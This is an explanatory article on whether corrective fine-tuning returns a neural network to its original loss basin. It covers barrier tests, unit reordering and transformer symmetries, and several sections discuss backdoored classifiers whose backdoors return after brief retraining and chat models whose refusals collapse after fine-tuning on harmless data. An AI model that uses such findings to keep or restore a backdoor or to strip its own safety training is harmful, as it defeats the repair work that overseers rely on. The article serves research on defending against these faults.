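# Does corrective fine-tuning return a model to its original loss basin or to a new one?

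## What is a loss basin, and what would it mean for a repaired model to return to one?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. An image classifier's loss is high when it gives the correct labels little probability, and a language model's loss is high when it gives little probability to the words that actually come next. The usual training method is gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate scales the size of these steps. The steps are somewhat noisy because each is normally calculated from a small random batch of the examples.

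People often picture a model's loss as a landscape, where each possible setting of the weights is a point on the ground and the loss is the height at that point. Training moves the model downhill. A loss basin is a connected region of weight space where the loss on a stated dataset stays low. A loss barrier is the higher ground on a path from one basin to another.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished network on new data, usually far less than it first learned from. Developers fine-tune general language models to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or work in a field such as medicine. An attacker can also use fine-tuning to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the network misbehave whenever some trigger appears in the input. Even well-meant training on harmless material can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Corrective fine-tuning is further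 training meant to remove such a fault while keeping the model's other abilities.

Corrective fine-tuning involves three sets of weights: the original model before the damage, the corrupted model, and the restored model. Comparing the original with the corrupted model shows whether the damage moved the weights out of their basin. If it did not, the restored model may lie in the original basin only because the weights never left it. Comparing the corrupted with the restored model shows whether the repair moved the weights away from the region where the fault was, and comparing the original with the restored model shows whether they returned to the original basin. All three comparisons are necessary because the usual test checks for a rise in loss along the straight line between two models, and finding none for two of the pairs does not guarantee the same for the third. In a curved valley,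 for example, the straight lines from a model at the bend to a model in each arm can stay on the valley floor while the line between the arms crosses the hillside.

### A landscape with two basins

The smallest example has one weight, x, and the loss (x² − 1)². The loss is zero at x = −1 and x = +1, and rises to 1 between them, at x = 0. *BUMP* (2026) gives the usual definition of the barrier as the highest loss on the line between two points minus the average of the losses at its ends. The barrier here is therefore 1 − 0 = 1.

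Suppose the original model is at −1 and bad training pushes it to −0.4, where the loss is 0.71. The slope of the curve at x is 4x(x² − 1), which is about 1.34 here. Because the slope is positive, gradient descent moves left. With a learning rate of 0.1, successive steps take the model to −0.53, −0.69, −0.83, −0.93 and −0.98, and it settles at −1, where it began. If bad training instead pushes the model as far as 0.2, the slope is about −0.77, so descent moves right and the model settles at +1.

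Both restored models have a loss of exactly zero, so the final loss doesn't show which one returned to its original basin and which one ended up in a new one. The loss just after the damage doesn't predict this either. A model pushed the other way, to −1.5, has a loss of 1.56, far worse than the 0.92 at 0.2, but it still returns to −1. The outcome depends on which side of the ridge the weights are on after the damage.

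The two minima in this example are equally deep by choice. *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation* (2025) also works through a tilted version of the curve, in which one minimum is lower and the final loss would show which basin the model had reached. Trained networks, however, can come close to the case of equal depth. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied text classifiers that all started from the same language model, BERT, and differed only in a random seed, which set the order of the training data and the starting weights of the final layer. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The classifiers did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but the straight lines between some of them crossed a barrier, and the models fell into clusters on either side. On sentences built to expose shortcuts,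 one cluster tended to treat a sentence as following from another whenever the two shared their words, so that "The dog was scared by the cat" would follow from "The dog scared the cat". The other cluster was more sensitive to sentence structure. Ordinary test scores showed little of this difference in mechanism, meaning the input features and internal computations that a model uses to reach its answer.

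The toy case also shows that the learning rate can change which basin the model ends in. If the model starts again from −0.4, on the original's side of the ridge, but with a learning rate of 0.7, the first step overshoots the minimum and lands at −1.34. The slope is steep there, so the second step carries the model over the ridge to 1.65. If the learning rate then drops to 0.1, the model settles at +1, in the other basin, whereas a low learning rate from the start would have returned it to the original minimum.

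Noise has a similar effect. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) explains that descent in tiny, noiseless steps stays trapped in its basin, whereas noisy training can get out, but only by passing through points of higher loss. This may take extremely long if the barrier is large relative to the noise. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) says that a higher learning rate or smaller batches increase the noise, and that a narrow minimum is much easier to escape than a wide, flat valley of the same depth. So where a repaired model ends up depends partly on the settings of the repair, and a result obtained at one learning rate may not hold at another.

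### The same basin need not mean the same weights

If we add a second weight, y, to the model but keep the loss as (x² − 1)², y has no effect on the loss, so the two minima stretch into level valley floors along x = −1 and x = +1. Suppose the original model is at (−1, −1) and the damage moves it to (−0.4, 1). Corrective training brings x back to −1 but leaves y at 1, because the slope in the y direction is zero everywhere. The restored model, at (−1, 1), has zero loss and is in the original basin, but it is two units away from the original model. A model at (+1, −1), in the other basin, is also two units away, so distance in weight space is a poor guide to whether two models share a basin.

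Large networks have an enormous number of directions in which the weights can change with little or no effect on the loss. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different settings of the weights compute the same function. Some of these settings differ only in the order of the hidden units within a layer, which are interchangeable. Comparisons between separately trained networks therefore often begin with permutation alignment, which reorders one network's units to match the other's.

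The toy landscape is misleading in one respect. Its ridge runs the whole length of the plane and blocks every path across, but in a space of millions of dimensions there is often a way around. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to do addition modulo 97. They found winding paths between independently trained copies along which accuracy never fell below 99.85%, and they conjecture that all the good solutions to this task form a single connected region. If any path counted, every well-trained copy of a network might be in "the same basin", and the term would then distinguish nothing. Researchers therefore mostly use a stricter test, linear mode connectivity, which requires a straight line without a barrier. Here, "sharing a basin" has that meaning unless a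 curved path is explicitly mentioned.

### A basin belongs to a dataset

The weight y had no effect on the loss defined above, but it might matter on other data. Suppose that (x² − 1)² is the loss on ordinary tasks, and that (y² − 1)² is the loss on a second dataset of dangerous requests the model should refuse. The original model at (−1, −1) and the restored model at (−1, 1) both have zero loss on both datasets. Along the straight line between them, the loss on ordinary tasks stays at zero, but the loss on dangerous requests rises to 1 at the midpoint, so the two models share a basin for ordinary accuracy but not for safety.

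Corrective fine-tuning can repair only damage that affects the loss on its training data. If the damage had left y at 0.5, further training on ordinary tasks would never have changed it. The model would have scored perfectly on those tasks while its loss on the dangerous requests stayed at 0.56.

Tian and colleagues define a low-loss region as the set of all weights whose loss on a given dataset is below a chosen threshold. The region depends on the network's architecture, the dataset, the loss function and the threshold, but not on the training method. Even two halves of the same dataset can have different regions. In their addition task, the network trains on half of the sums. With a random split, it reaches high accuracy on that half early and on the held-out half only much later, a delayed improvement called grokking. Tian and colleagues then changed only the split, so that a + b and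 b + a always fell in the same half. In ten repetitions, accuracy on the held-out sums stayed low. On their account, training can end in weights that are inside the low-loss region for one half of the data but outside the region for the other half.

In language models, the safety landscape seems to have a different shape from that of general ability. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes experiments that shifted the weights of safety-trained models in random directions. Small shifts left safety intact, but beyond a certain point it collapsed abruptly. Performance on other tasks was best at the unshifted weights and declined gradually from there. A modest shift could therefore reduce a model's general ability without affecting its safety, while a slightly larger one might remove that safety altogether.

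A repair can also be nearly complete on one dataset and half finished on another. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports an attempt to restore Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an openly available language model, after fine-tuning had made it unsafe. It compares the losses of the original and restored models example by example. On harmful prompts, the correlation reached 0.996 by the third step of the restoration, where 1 means perfect agreement. On a set of ordinary instructions, it rose from 0.014 to only 0.460. A claim that a model has been restored is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the data. These figures also describe only behaviour, and two models with similar losses may still have a barrier between them.

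When the aim is to make a model forget something, the test has to cover two datasets. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) requires the loss along the path to stay low on the data the model should keep and high on the data it should forget. A sudden drop in loss on the data it should forget counts as the barrier, because it would mean that some model along the path had the unwanted knowledge.

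### Two kinds of repair

Whether a return to the original basin is desirable depends on how well the original model worked. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) started with GPT-2 small, an early language model that could complete sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" with the right name. They damaged this ability by fine-tuning the model on sentences that ended with a wrong name, then retrained it on correct ones. Because the original model could do the task, the repair can be judged by how closely the restored model matches it in behaviour and mechanism.

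In other cases the fault was there from the start. Someone who downloads an image classifier trained on poisoned data has no clean version to return to, because the earliest weights available already contain the backdoor. The same is largely true of a language model that picked up dangerous or private information during its initial training. The relevant comparison is then between the corrupted and the restored model, and staying close to the starting weights may be the problem. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, found that classifiers apparently cleaned by several standard methods regained their backdoors after brief retraining on a few poisoned images. They attributed this to the cleaned models not having moved far enough from the backdoored model. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic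 Mode Connectivity*, had earlier raised the same concern about image classifiers that rely on a misleading cue, such as the background of a photograph instead of the object in it. Ordinary fine-tuning on images without the cue could leave a classifier in its original basin and still reliant on the cue.

The safety training of language models fits neither description neatly. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models that had refused almost all harmful requests. After only 100 harmless examples, some of these models complied with up to 85.7% of such requests, and a few safety examples restored the refusals. The original models were sound in the sense that they refused, but Guo and colleagues argue that safety training mostly directs a model's existing representations of harmful content towards refusal and leaves the content itself in place. A perfect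 return to such an original would presumably bring back its fragility along with its good behaviour.

The location of a repaired model's weights matters because behaviour alone can mislead. Guo and colleagues halved the success rate of harmful requests by making the damaged model's answers begin with a fixed refusal phrase, without changing any weights. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) concerns models that began to misbehave more broadly after narrow fine-tuning. A small number of good examples seemed to cure them almost at once, but much of the apparent cure came from differences in response length in the training data.

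The stakes are higher for a developer who publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then retrain the model and the developer cannot take it back. According to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones. IISD's summary of the 2026 edition, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, notes that their misuse is also harder to prevent and trace. If a restored model still lies next to the corrupted one, a little further training by someone else may be enough to bring the fault back.

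## How can one tell whether two sets of weights share a basin?

The usual test measures the loss at points along the straight line between two models, A and B. Both must have the same architecture, so that every weight in A has a counterpart in B. For any λ between 0 and 1, the interpolated model has the weights (1 − λ)A + λB, so at λ = 0.5 every weight is the average of the two. The experimenter picks a dataset, measures the interpolated model's loss on it at several values of λ without further training, and plots the results against λ, where any hump in the curve is the barrier.

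Researchers measure the hump in different ways. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, subtract the weighted average of the endpoint losses, where L stands for the loss:

barrier = max over λ of { L((1 − λ)A + λB) − [(1 − λ)L(A) + λL(B)] }

This is the furthest that the loss curve rises above a straight line drawn between its own two ends. Another option is to subtract the loss of the worse endpoint:

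barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)A + λB) − max(L(A), L(B))

The two formulas can disagree about whether a barrier exists when the loss climbs early on the way to the worse model but never exceeds that model's loss. Suppose A has a loss of 0.2, B has a loss of 1.0, and the loss along the path is furthest above the weighted average at the midpoint, where it is 0.9 and the average is 0.6. The first formula gives a barrier of 0.3. The second gives none, because it counts only loss higher than both endpoints, and 0.9 is lower than B's loss. Two sound models usually have similar losses, so the formulas nearly agree. But a sound model and a corrupted one have very different losses on any data that exposes the fault, so the choice of formula can determine whether they count as sharing a basin.

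The formula used earlier for the one-weight landscape subtracts the average of the endpoint losses from the highest loss on the path. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, define it only for models with roughly equal losses. If A had a loss of 0.2 and B a loss of 1.0, the formula would give a barrier of 0.4 even if the loss rose evenly from A to B, because B's loss is 0.4 above the average.

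Any measured loss also fluctuates with the choice of test examples, so a barrier is never exactly zero. Researchers typically count two models as connected if the barrier is smaller than the expected sampling noise, according to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024). Sharma and colleagues also use a looser term, "essentially linearly connected", for pairs whose barrier falls significantly once the units are in matching order, even if some barrier remains.

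### Curved paths and chains of models

Researchers had found winding paths around loss barriers before Tian and colleagues found them for modular addition. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) credits two groups, led by Draxler and Garipov, with the first large-scale construction of low-loss curves between independently trained networks. In a simple version of the method, the experimenter fixes the two models, places a third set of weights between them as a bend, and trains only the bend to reduce the loss at random points along the path. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that the straight line between independently trained models often has a severe barrier at its midpoint.

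Finding a low-loss curve between two sets of weights is weak evidence that they share a basin, because the search can adjust millions of weights to minimise the same loss that the test measures. The evidence is even weaker for a repaired model, because corrective training itself traces a path from the corrupted model to the restored one, and the loss on the corrective data mostly falls along the way. A path without a high loss barrier is therefore almost guaranteed, wherever the repair ended. Such paths do not always exist between two solutions, however. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that in some linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices, the zero-loss solutions form separate pieces that no continuous zero-loss path connects unless the units are reordered.

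Under the straight-line test, a model can share a basin with each of two others that do not share one with each other. For example, a model with two weights, x and y, and loss 16x²y² has zero loss everywhere on both axes. The loss therefore stays at zero along the lines from (1, 0) to (0, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1), but the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) passes through (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is 1. If (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1) were an original, a corrupted and a restored model, with the loss measured on ordinary tasks, neither the damage nor the repair would have crossed a barrier, but the straight line between the original and restored models would. It is therefore safe to say that two models are in "the same basin" when that pair has been tested, but risky to use the phrase for a place to which many models belong.

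### The same network in a different order

Hidden units are interchangeable, but reordering them can by itself create a barrier. For example, a network might have one input, x, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies x by an incoming weight and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the sum of the two results, each multiplied by an outgoing weight. If the incoming weights are 1 and −1 and both outgoing weights are 1, the first unit outputs x when x is positive and the second outputs −x when x is negative, so the network computes |x|, the absolute value of x.

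Swapping the two units changes the incoming weights to −1 and 1 and leaves the outgoing weights at 1 and 1, so the network still computes |x|. But the average of the two copies has incoming weights of 0 and 0, so its output is zero for every input. A network a fraction λ of the way from one copy to the other computes |1 − 2λ| times |x|. If the loss is the average squared error on the inputs 1 and −1, it is 0 at both ends, 0.25 a quarter of the way along and 1 at the midpoint. The copies are also far apart, at a distance of 2.83, while the original is only 2 away from a network whose weights are all zero.

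Real networks have a vast number of such copies. Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10^55,109 possible orderings for ResNet-50, a common image classifier. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment in which Entezari and colleagues randomly reordered a single trained network. The copies fell into separate basins, with barriers between them about as high as those between independently trained networks.

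A reordered copy also responds to training exactly as the original does. Suppose each version of the |x| network takes one step of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.1, towards an output of 2 at x = 1. In the original, only the first unit is active, and its incoming and outgoing weights both rise from 1 to 1.2, so the output becomes 1.44. In the swapped copy, the second unit changes in the same way, and the output is again 1.44. Bürgin and colleagues state the general rule that gradient-based training is equivariant under permutations. This means that reordering the units and then training gives the same result as training and then reordering them, provided the data and any random choices correspond.

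If the hidden units of a backdoored classifier are shuffled along with their connections, the new weights might lie far from the original ones and behind a high barrier. The trigger would still work on exactly the same images, and further training would strengthen or weaken the backdoor at exactly the same rate. Distance or a barrier between the corrupted and restored models is therefore not evidence of a repair until someone has ruled out a mere reordering of units.

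### Putting the units back in order

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most loss barriers between independently trained networks come from differences in the order of their units. *Git Re-Basin* tested this with three methods for reordering one network's units to match the other's.

Weight matching uses only the weights to find the reordering of B that brings it closest to A. In the |x| example, the original's first unit and the copy's second unit both have an incoming weight of 1, so the method pairs them, and both the distance and the barrier fall to zero. Deeper networks are harder because reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next. Finding the best order for all layers together is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. The algorithm therefore holds all layers but one fixed, finds the best pairing for that layer, moves on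 to another, and repeats until nothing changes. This usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes, but it can stop at an order that is not the best.

Activation matching runs the same examples through both networks and pairs the units that respond most alike. It can treat each layer separately, but the result may depend on the examples. Lubana and colleagues compared image classifiers that relied on different cues, and matched their units using images without the added cue. They suspected that this choice made little difference because one model in each pair ignored the cue anyway. The third method learns how to order the units by directly lowering the loss of the averaged network. It gave the best results of the three but took by far the most computing time.

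Ainsworth and colleagues removed the barrier completely for simple networks that classify handwritten digits, and for very wide versions of the ResNet image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A barrier remained for ResNets of ordinary width, though matching lowered it by 67% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Ainsworth and colleagues also built solutions by hand that no reordering could connect, so if the conjecture holds, it holds only for the kind of solution that ordinary training finds.

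Given these results, finding a reordering that removes the barrier shows that the models share a basin up to the order of their units, but failing to find one doesn't show that they are in different basins. Ainsworth and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues both point out that the right order may still be among the vast number that the algorithm never tried.

Sharma and colleagues distinguish weak connectivity, in which each pair of networks may need its own reordering of units, from strong connectivity, in which each network has one order that works with all the others. They argue that earlier experiments supported only the weak kind. With only weak connectivity, comparisons among the original, corrupted and restored models could be inconsistent, because the restored model may be in one order when compared with the original and in another when compared with the corrupted model. *Permutation-Based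 Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes a search method that avoids this by requiring cycle consistency, meaning that going from A's order to B's, then to C's and back to A's must return every unit to its starting place.

*Mode Combinability* (2023) aligned two networks to a third and found that they were then connected to each other as well, although it used a ResNet-20 widened to 40 times its usual width. Sharma and colleagues found that a single reordering could align two training runs step by step, and that it also worked for the other networks in the same basin. So if an original and a corrupted model share a basin, one reordering will probably work for both.

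### Why transformers need more than reordering

Language models have more ways to hide a match. In a transformer, each layer contains feed-forward units like those above, and attention heads, parallel components that combine information from different positions in the text. The layers communicate through the residual stream, a running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Theus and colleagues describe four kinds of change that leave the network's output the same:

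- **Permutations** reorder feed-forward units or whole attention heads.
- **Semi-permutations** can also split a component into weighted parts. Two half-strength copies of a head, for example, do the same work as the original.
- **Orthogonal transformations** rotate or reflect the entire residual stream, with every layer's weights adjusted to compensate. This works because the usual normalisation step depends on the overall length of the list and not on its direction.
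- **Invertible transformations** act inside a head. The attention scores depend only on the product of two matrices, so multiplying one by any invertible matrix and undoing this in the other changes nothing.

Ordinary matching algorithms can even change the function a transformer computes. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, point out that an algorithm that treats all the heads in a layer as one block may mix units from different heads. A barrier measured after such a change would not describe the model the experimenter meant to test. Their method pairs whole heads first, then reorders units only within each pair.

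Theus and colleagues' most effective method, learned matching, starts from weight matching and then trains the transformations to lower the loss of interpolated models. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended the idea by transforming both models instead of one. They applied it to several models, including Pythia, a family of research language models. The table gives the barriers between independently trained models. The datasets differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

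| Models and test data | Plain interpolation | Weight matching | Best learned matching | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 | Theus and colleagues |
| Small GPT-2 models, BookCorpus | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 | Theus and colleagues |
| Pythia-160M, WikiText | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 | Li and Shen |
| Pythia-1B, WikiText | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 | Li and Shen |

For Pythia, weight matching hardly helped, and with the larger model it raised the barrier slightly. A barrier that remains after weight matching is therefore weak evidence that two language models really differ. Learned matching does not always succeed either. Li and Shen found a much higher barrier for OLMo-7B, another openly available language model, than for Pythia models of similar size. They suggest that training data, starting weights and the course of training may all contribute.

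Success with learned matching also needs careful interpretation, because the matching is trained on the same loss that the test measures. The search for a curve has this problem too, although learned matching, unlike that search, keeps each endpoint's function intact. If learned matching can put independently trained language models into one basin, it can presumably do the same for most restored models, whatever their history. The test would then be much less able to distinguish a return to the original basin from a move to a new one. Plain interpolation is a stricter test and, for models with a common history, a more informative one.

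Bürgin and colleagues add that some changes preserve a network's output only approximately, and only on the kind of input it normally receives. Two networks related by such a change may agree closely on ordinary data but differ substantially on other inputs. For a backdoored model, those inputs could include images with the trigger, so an alignment that allows approximate equivalence needs to be tested on triggered images too.

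### When a repaired model needs alignment

Most work on alignment concerns networks that started from different random weights. The original, corrupted and restored models have a common ancestor, and fine-tuning usually leaves each unit with roughly the same function. *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models* (2022) examined two copies of RoBERTa fine-tuned on different datasets of text labelled by emotion. Weight matching left every unit in its place. Activation matching reordered the units, but averaging the models after this reordering produced a far worse model than averaging them without any matching.

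Alignment can do harm, so a sensible first step is to run weight matching on the three models and check whether it returns the identity permutation. If it does, the straight-line test without alignment is the right one, and any barrier probably has a cause other than the order of the units. If it returns a different order, the experimenter should measure the barrier before and after applying it, because a reordering that raises the barrier is probably a mistake by the algorithm.

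Heavy damage might actually change the order of the units. Suppose bad training moves the incoming weights of the |x| network from 1 and −1 to −0.1 and 0.1, just past the point where the output is zero, and leaves the outgoing weights at 1. Corrective training in small steps on the inputs 1 and −1 then settles near incoming weights of −0.79 and 0.79, with outgoing weights of 1.27. The restored network computes |x| again, but the two units have swapped roles. On the straight line back to the original weights, the loss climbs to 1. If the units are swapped back before interpolating, the barrier almost disappears, and the network at the midpoint computes about 1.01 times |x|. Interpolation without the swap would have wrongly suggested that the repair had found a new solution rather than the old one with its units reordered.

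A high learning rate could have the same effect by moving the weights past such a point during the repair. Destroying or reinitialising whole layers seems even more likely to do this, because nothing then ties a unit to its former function. The next section covers how far ordinary fine-tuning moves a model.

Sometimes a model's history is in doubt, for instance when its publisher claims that it is new. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) recovers a likely reordering of units between two language models, then calculates how probable such a good match would be if the models were unrelated. The calculation accounts for the huge number of orderings that could have matched by chance. Such a test could expose a corrupted model whose owner had merely shuffled its units.

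### How the measurement can mislead

Two models in the same basin may appear to have a barrier between them if they use batch normalisation, as many image classifiers do. Batch normalisation stores the average and spread of each unit's values during training and uses them to keep the signal at a steady scale. Averaging two networks' stored statistics generally does not give the correct statistics for the averaged network, so interpolated networks often fail. The standard remedy is to run training data through each interpolated network and recompute the statistics.

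Networks without batch normalisation have a related problem called variance collapse. When two networks are only partly aligned, averaging their weights partly cancels their units' signals. The signal weakens with each layer until the output is almost the same for every input. The REPAIR method corrects this by shifting and rescaling each unit's values so that their mean and spread match those of the two original networks. Qu and Horvath (2024), in *Rethinking Model Re-Basin and Linear Mode Connectivity*, tested it on pairs of VGG16 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. After weight matching, the averaged network classified only 14% of test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. REPAIR raised this to 75%, and rescaling without the shift raised it to 84%.

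However, the corrected network is no longer on the straight line between the two sets of weights, so Qu and Horvath define a separate "normalized" barrier for it. A study of a repair should state which barrier it reports. The correction can also hide a real barrier. In the unaligned |x| example, the network a quarter of the way along computes half of |x|, and rescaling its units would restore |x| exactly. Rescaling works at every point except the midpoint, where the units' values are all zero, so an experimenter who skipped the midpoint would find no barrier.

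The number of points checked along the line also matters because the barrier, which is usually near the middle between two sound models, may be elsewhere when one of them is damaged. Suppose a model has a single weight x and a loss of (x² − 1)², with the original at x = −1 and a corrupted version at x = 0.2. The loss at the midpoint is 0.71, less than the corrupted model's 0.92, but the loss peaks at 1, 83% of the way from the original to the corrupted model. If the barrier is calculated by subtracting the worse endpoint's loss, checking only the midpoint would miss it.

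*BUMP* shows that, between aligned image classifiers, test accuracy can rise slightly near either endpoint before dropping towards the middle. The gain averaged only 0.18 percentage points for ResNet-20 networks 16 times the usual width, but it appeared consistently. The best position, chosen on the training data, was λ = 0.1 for those networks, 0.0075 for ResNets of half that width and 0.003 for one small network of another type. A grid of 25 equally spaced points has gaps of about 0.04, and Li and Shen measured the accuracy of their vision models at intervals of 0.1, so both could miss the narrower peaks. A small peak in accuracy doesn't undermine a claim of connectivity, but the same grids could also miss an equally narrow ridge in the loss. It therefore makes sense to sample more densely close to both models, especially when the repair moved the weights only a short way.

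Very wide networks can pass the test for another reason. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different starting weights and averaged them without any alignment. As the networks grew wider, the averaged network became almost as accurate as the two originals. For ResNet-20 at 32 times the usual width, the accuracy barrier was 2.7 percentage points. Before any rescaling, the averaged network's loss remained well above that of the originals, even in wide networks, because averaging had weakened the output signal. The network usually predicted the right label but gave it too little probability. Multiplying the outputs by a suitable constant, which leaves the predicted labels unchanged, cut the loss barrier to 0.087.

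Ito and colleagues attribute this to each network using only a small share of the available directions in weight space. When there is enough room, the two networks barely interfere with each other, and averaging their weights has much the same effect as combining their predictions. Weakening weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, made the networks use more directions, and the effect disappeared. In sufficiently wide networks, accuracy stayed high even when they shuffled the units at random before averaging. The lack of a barrier in such networks is therefore not evidence that two models have a common origin or use the same mechanism, and a restored model could pass the test against both the original and the corrupted model.

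## Does ordinary fine-tuning leave the basin of the model it started from?

Evidence about where corrective fine-tuning leads needs to be compared with a baseline from ordinary fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning almost never crosses a loss barrier, it is not unusual for a restored model to share a basin with the corrupted one. Image classifiers fine-tuned from the same weights usually have no barrier between them. The evidence for language models is more mixed, and most of it comes from models far smaller than those in use today.

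Most of the experiments compare two "siblings", models fine-tuned from the same weights, rather than a fine-tuned model and its "parent", the model it started from. One practical reason is that the parent often has no trained output layer for the new task. Its loss on that task is then about as bad as guessing, and the loss mostly decreases along the line from parent to child.

Comparing siblings with each other can give a different result from comparing each with its parent. In the 16x²y² landscape, two siblings can each have a barrier-free line to their parent but a barrier between them. In the one-weight landscape, two siblings could both cross the ridge from −1 to +1 and end up in the same basin, outside their parent's.

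### When training settles on a basin

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked how early in training the final basin is decided. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different random order of examples and different random alterations to the images. They measured the error at 30 points on the line between the finished copies. If the highest error was less than 2 percentage points above the copies' average error, they counted the copies as connected.

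When the copies separated before any training, only those of LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, were connected. For the larger networks, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. On CIFAR-10, the copies were connected if they separated after 1.5% of training for a VGG-16 network and 3% for a ResNet-20. On ImageNet, this took 16% of training for Inception-v3 and 20% for ResNet-50.

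Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could have explained the result. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments, giving every pair of copies a full-length training run and resetting the learning rate to its initial value. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the earlier experiments. So a long run at the usual learning rate does not by itself separate the copies, provided the network they were copied from had already trained for long enough.

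These figures are for test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any of the starting points tested. The copies also kept training on the same data, whereas fine-tuning normally uses new data.

### Image classifiers fine-tuned on new data

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, changed the data as well. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on 50,000 images of one of four kinds: photographs, clip art, quick sketches or chest X-rays. For comparison, they trained the same network on each dataset from random weights. The network had no batch normalisation, so outdated stored statistics could not create a false barrier.

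They found no barrier between two models fine-tuned on the same data, and some models along the line between them performed slightly better than either one. Models trained from scratch had barriers between them, and these were only slightly lower when both runs began with the same random weights. A shared starting point was therefore not enough to remove the barrier. This agrees with Frankle and colleagues' finding that the initial weights of a ResNet-50 do not yet determine which basin it will reach.

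The fine-tuned models were also closer together in weight space:

| New data | Two fine-tuned models | Fine-tuned model and its parent | Two models trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 165 | 815 |
| Clip art | 178 | 157 | 822 |
| Quick sketches | 219 | 195 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 237 | 255 |

For chest X-rays, there was a clear barrier between the models trained from scratch but not between the fine-tuned ones, even though the models trained from scratch were only about a quarter further apart. Proximity alone therefore does not explain why fine-tuned models are connected.

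Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stays in the pretrained model's basin, although they measured loss along straight lines between models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, not between a fine-tuned model and its starting point. Their closest test of the latter moved one part of the network at a time back towards its starting weights while the rest stayed fixed. In networks trained from scratch, they noticed a transition point along this path, which they thought might mark a change of basin. They describe no such point for fine-tuned networks, but a barrier could still appear when all the parts move together.

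They also extended the line beyond the two fine-tuned models and found that both lay close to the edge of the low-error region. Fine-tuning may therefore keep a model within a basin but move it near the edge, at least in that direction.

### Language classifiers that split into groups

The classifiers that Juneja and colleagues studied were also all fine-tuned from one model, BERT, but some pairs had barriers between them. Juneja and colleagues took 100 of the models from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), which were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, two of these 100 models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

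Juneja and colleagues used 512 examples to measure the loss at every tenth of the line between each pair of models. They then calculated the "convexity gap", which is the largest barrier between any two points on the line. Grouping the models by this measure put 12 in one cluster and the rest in a larger one.

The two clusters averaged 83.9% and 84.4% accuracy on ordinary sentences. On sentence pairs that share their words but do not follow from each other, the smaller cluster got only 9.6% right and the larger one 30.1%. Guessing would get 50%, so even the better cluster usually treated shared words as a sign that one sentence implied the other. The larger cluster also tended to make its own kind of error, treating any clause inside a sentence as implied by it, such as inferring "The dog barked" from "If the dog barked, the cat ran". The barrier therefore separated the models by which shortcut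 they used more than by how good they were.

The order of the hidden units doesn't seem to explain the split either. Juneja and colleagues applied the matching methods from *Git Re-Basin* within each attention head, which left every unit in place. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) found that comparing the models' internal activity on ordinary sentences was enough to tell the two groups apart, without any of the specially built examples.

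The pattern was weaker on two other tasks. Classifiers that detect duplicate questions also formed clusters, but the clusters had similar scores on a diagnostic set of reworded questions, at 0.436 and 0.424 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among 48 models that judged whether sentences were grammatical, all the substantial barriers involved a single outlier. It did better than the others on sentences from unfamiliar sources, so separation from the main group does not necessarily indicate a fault.

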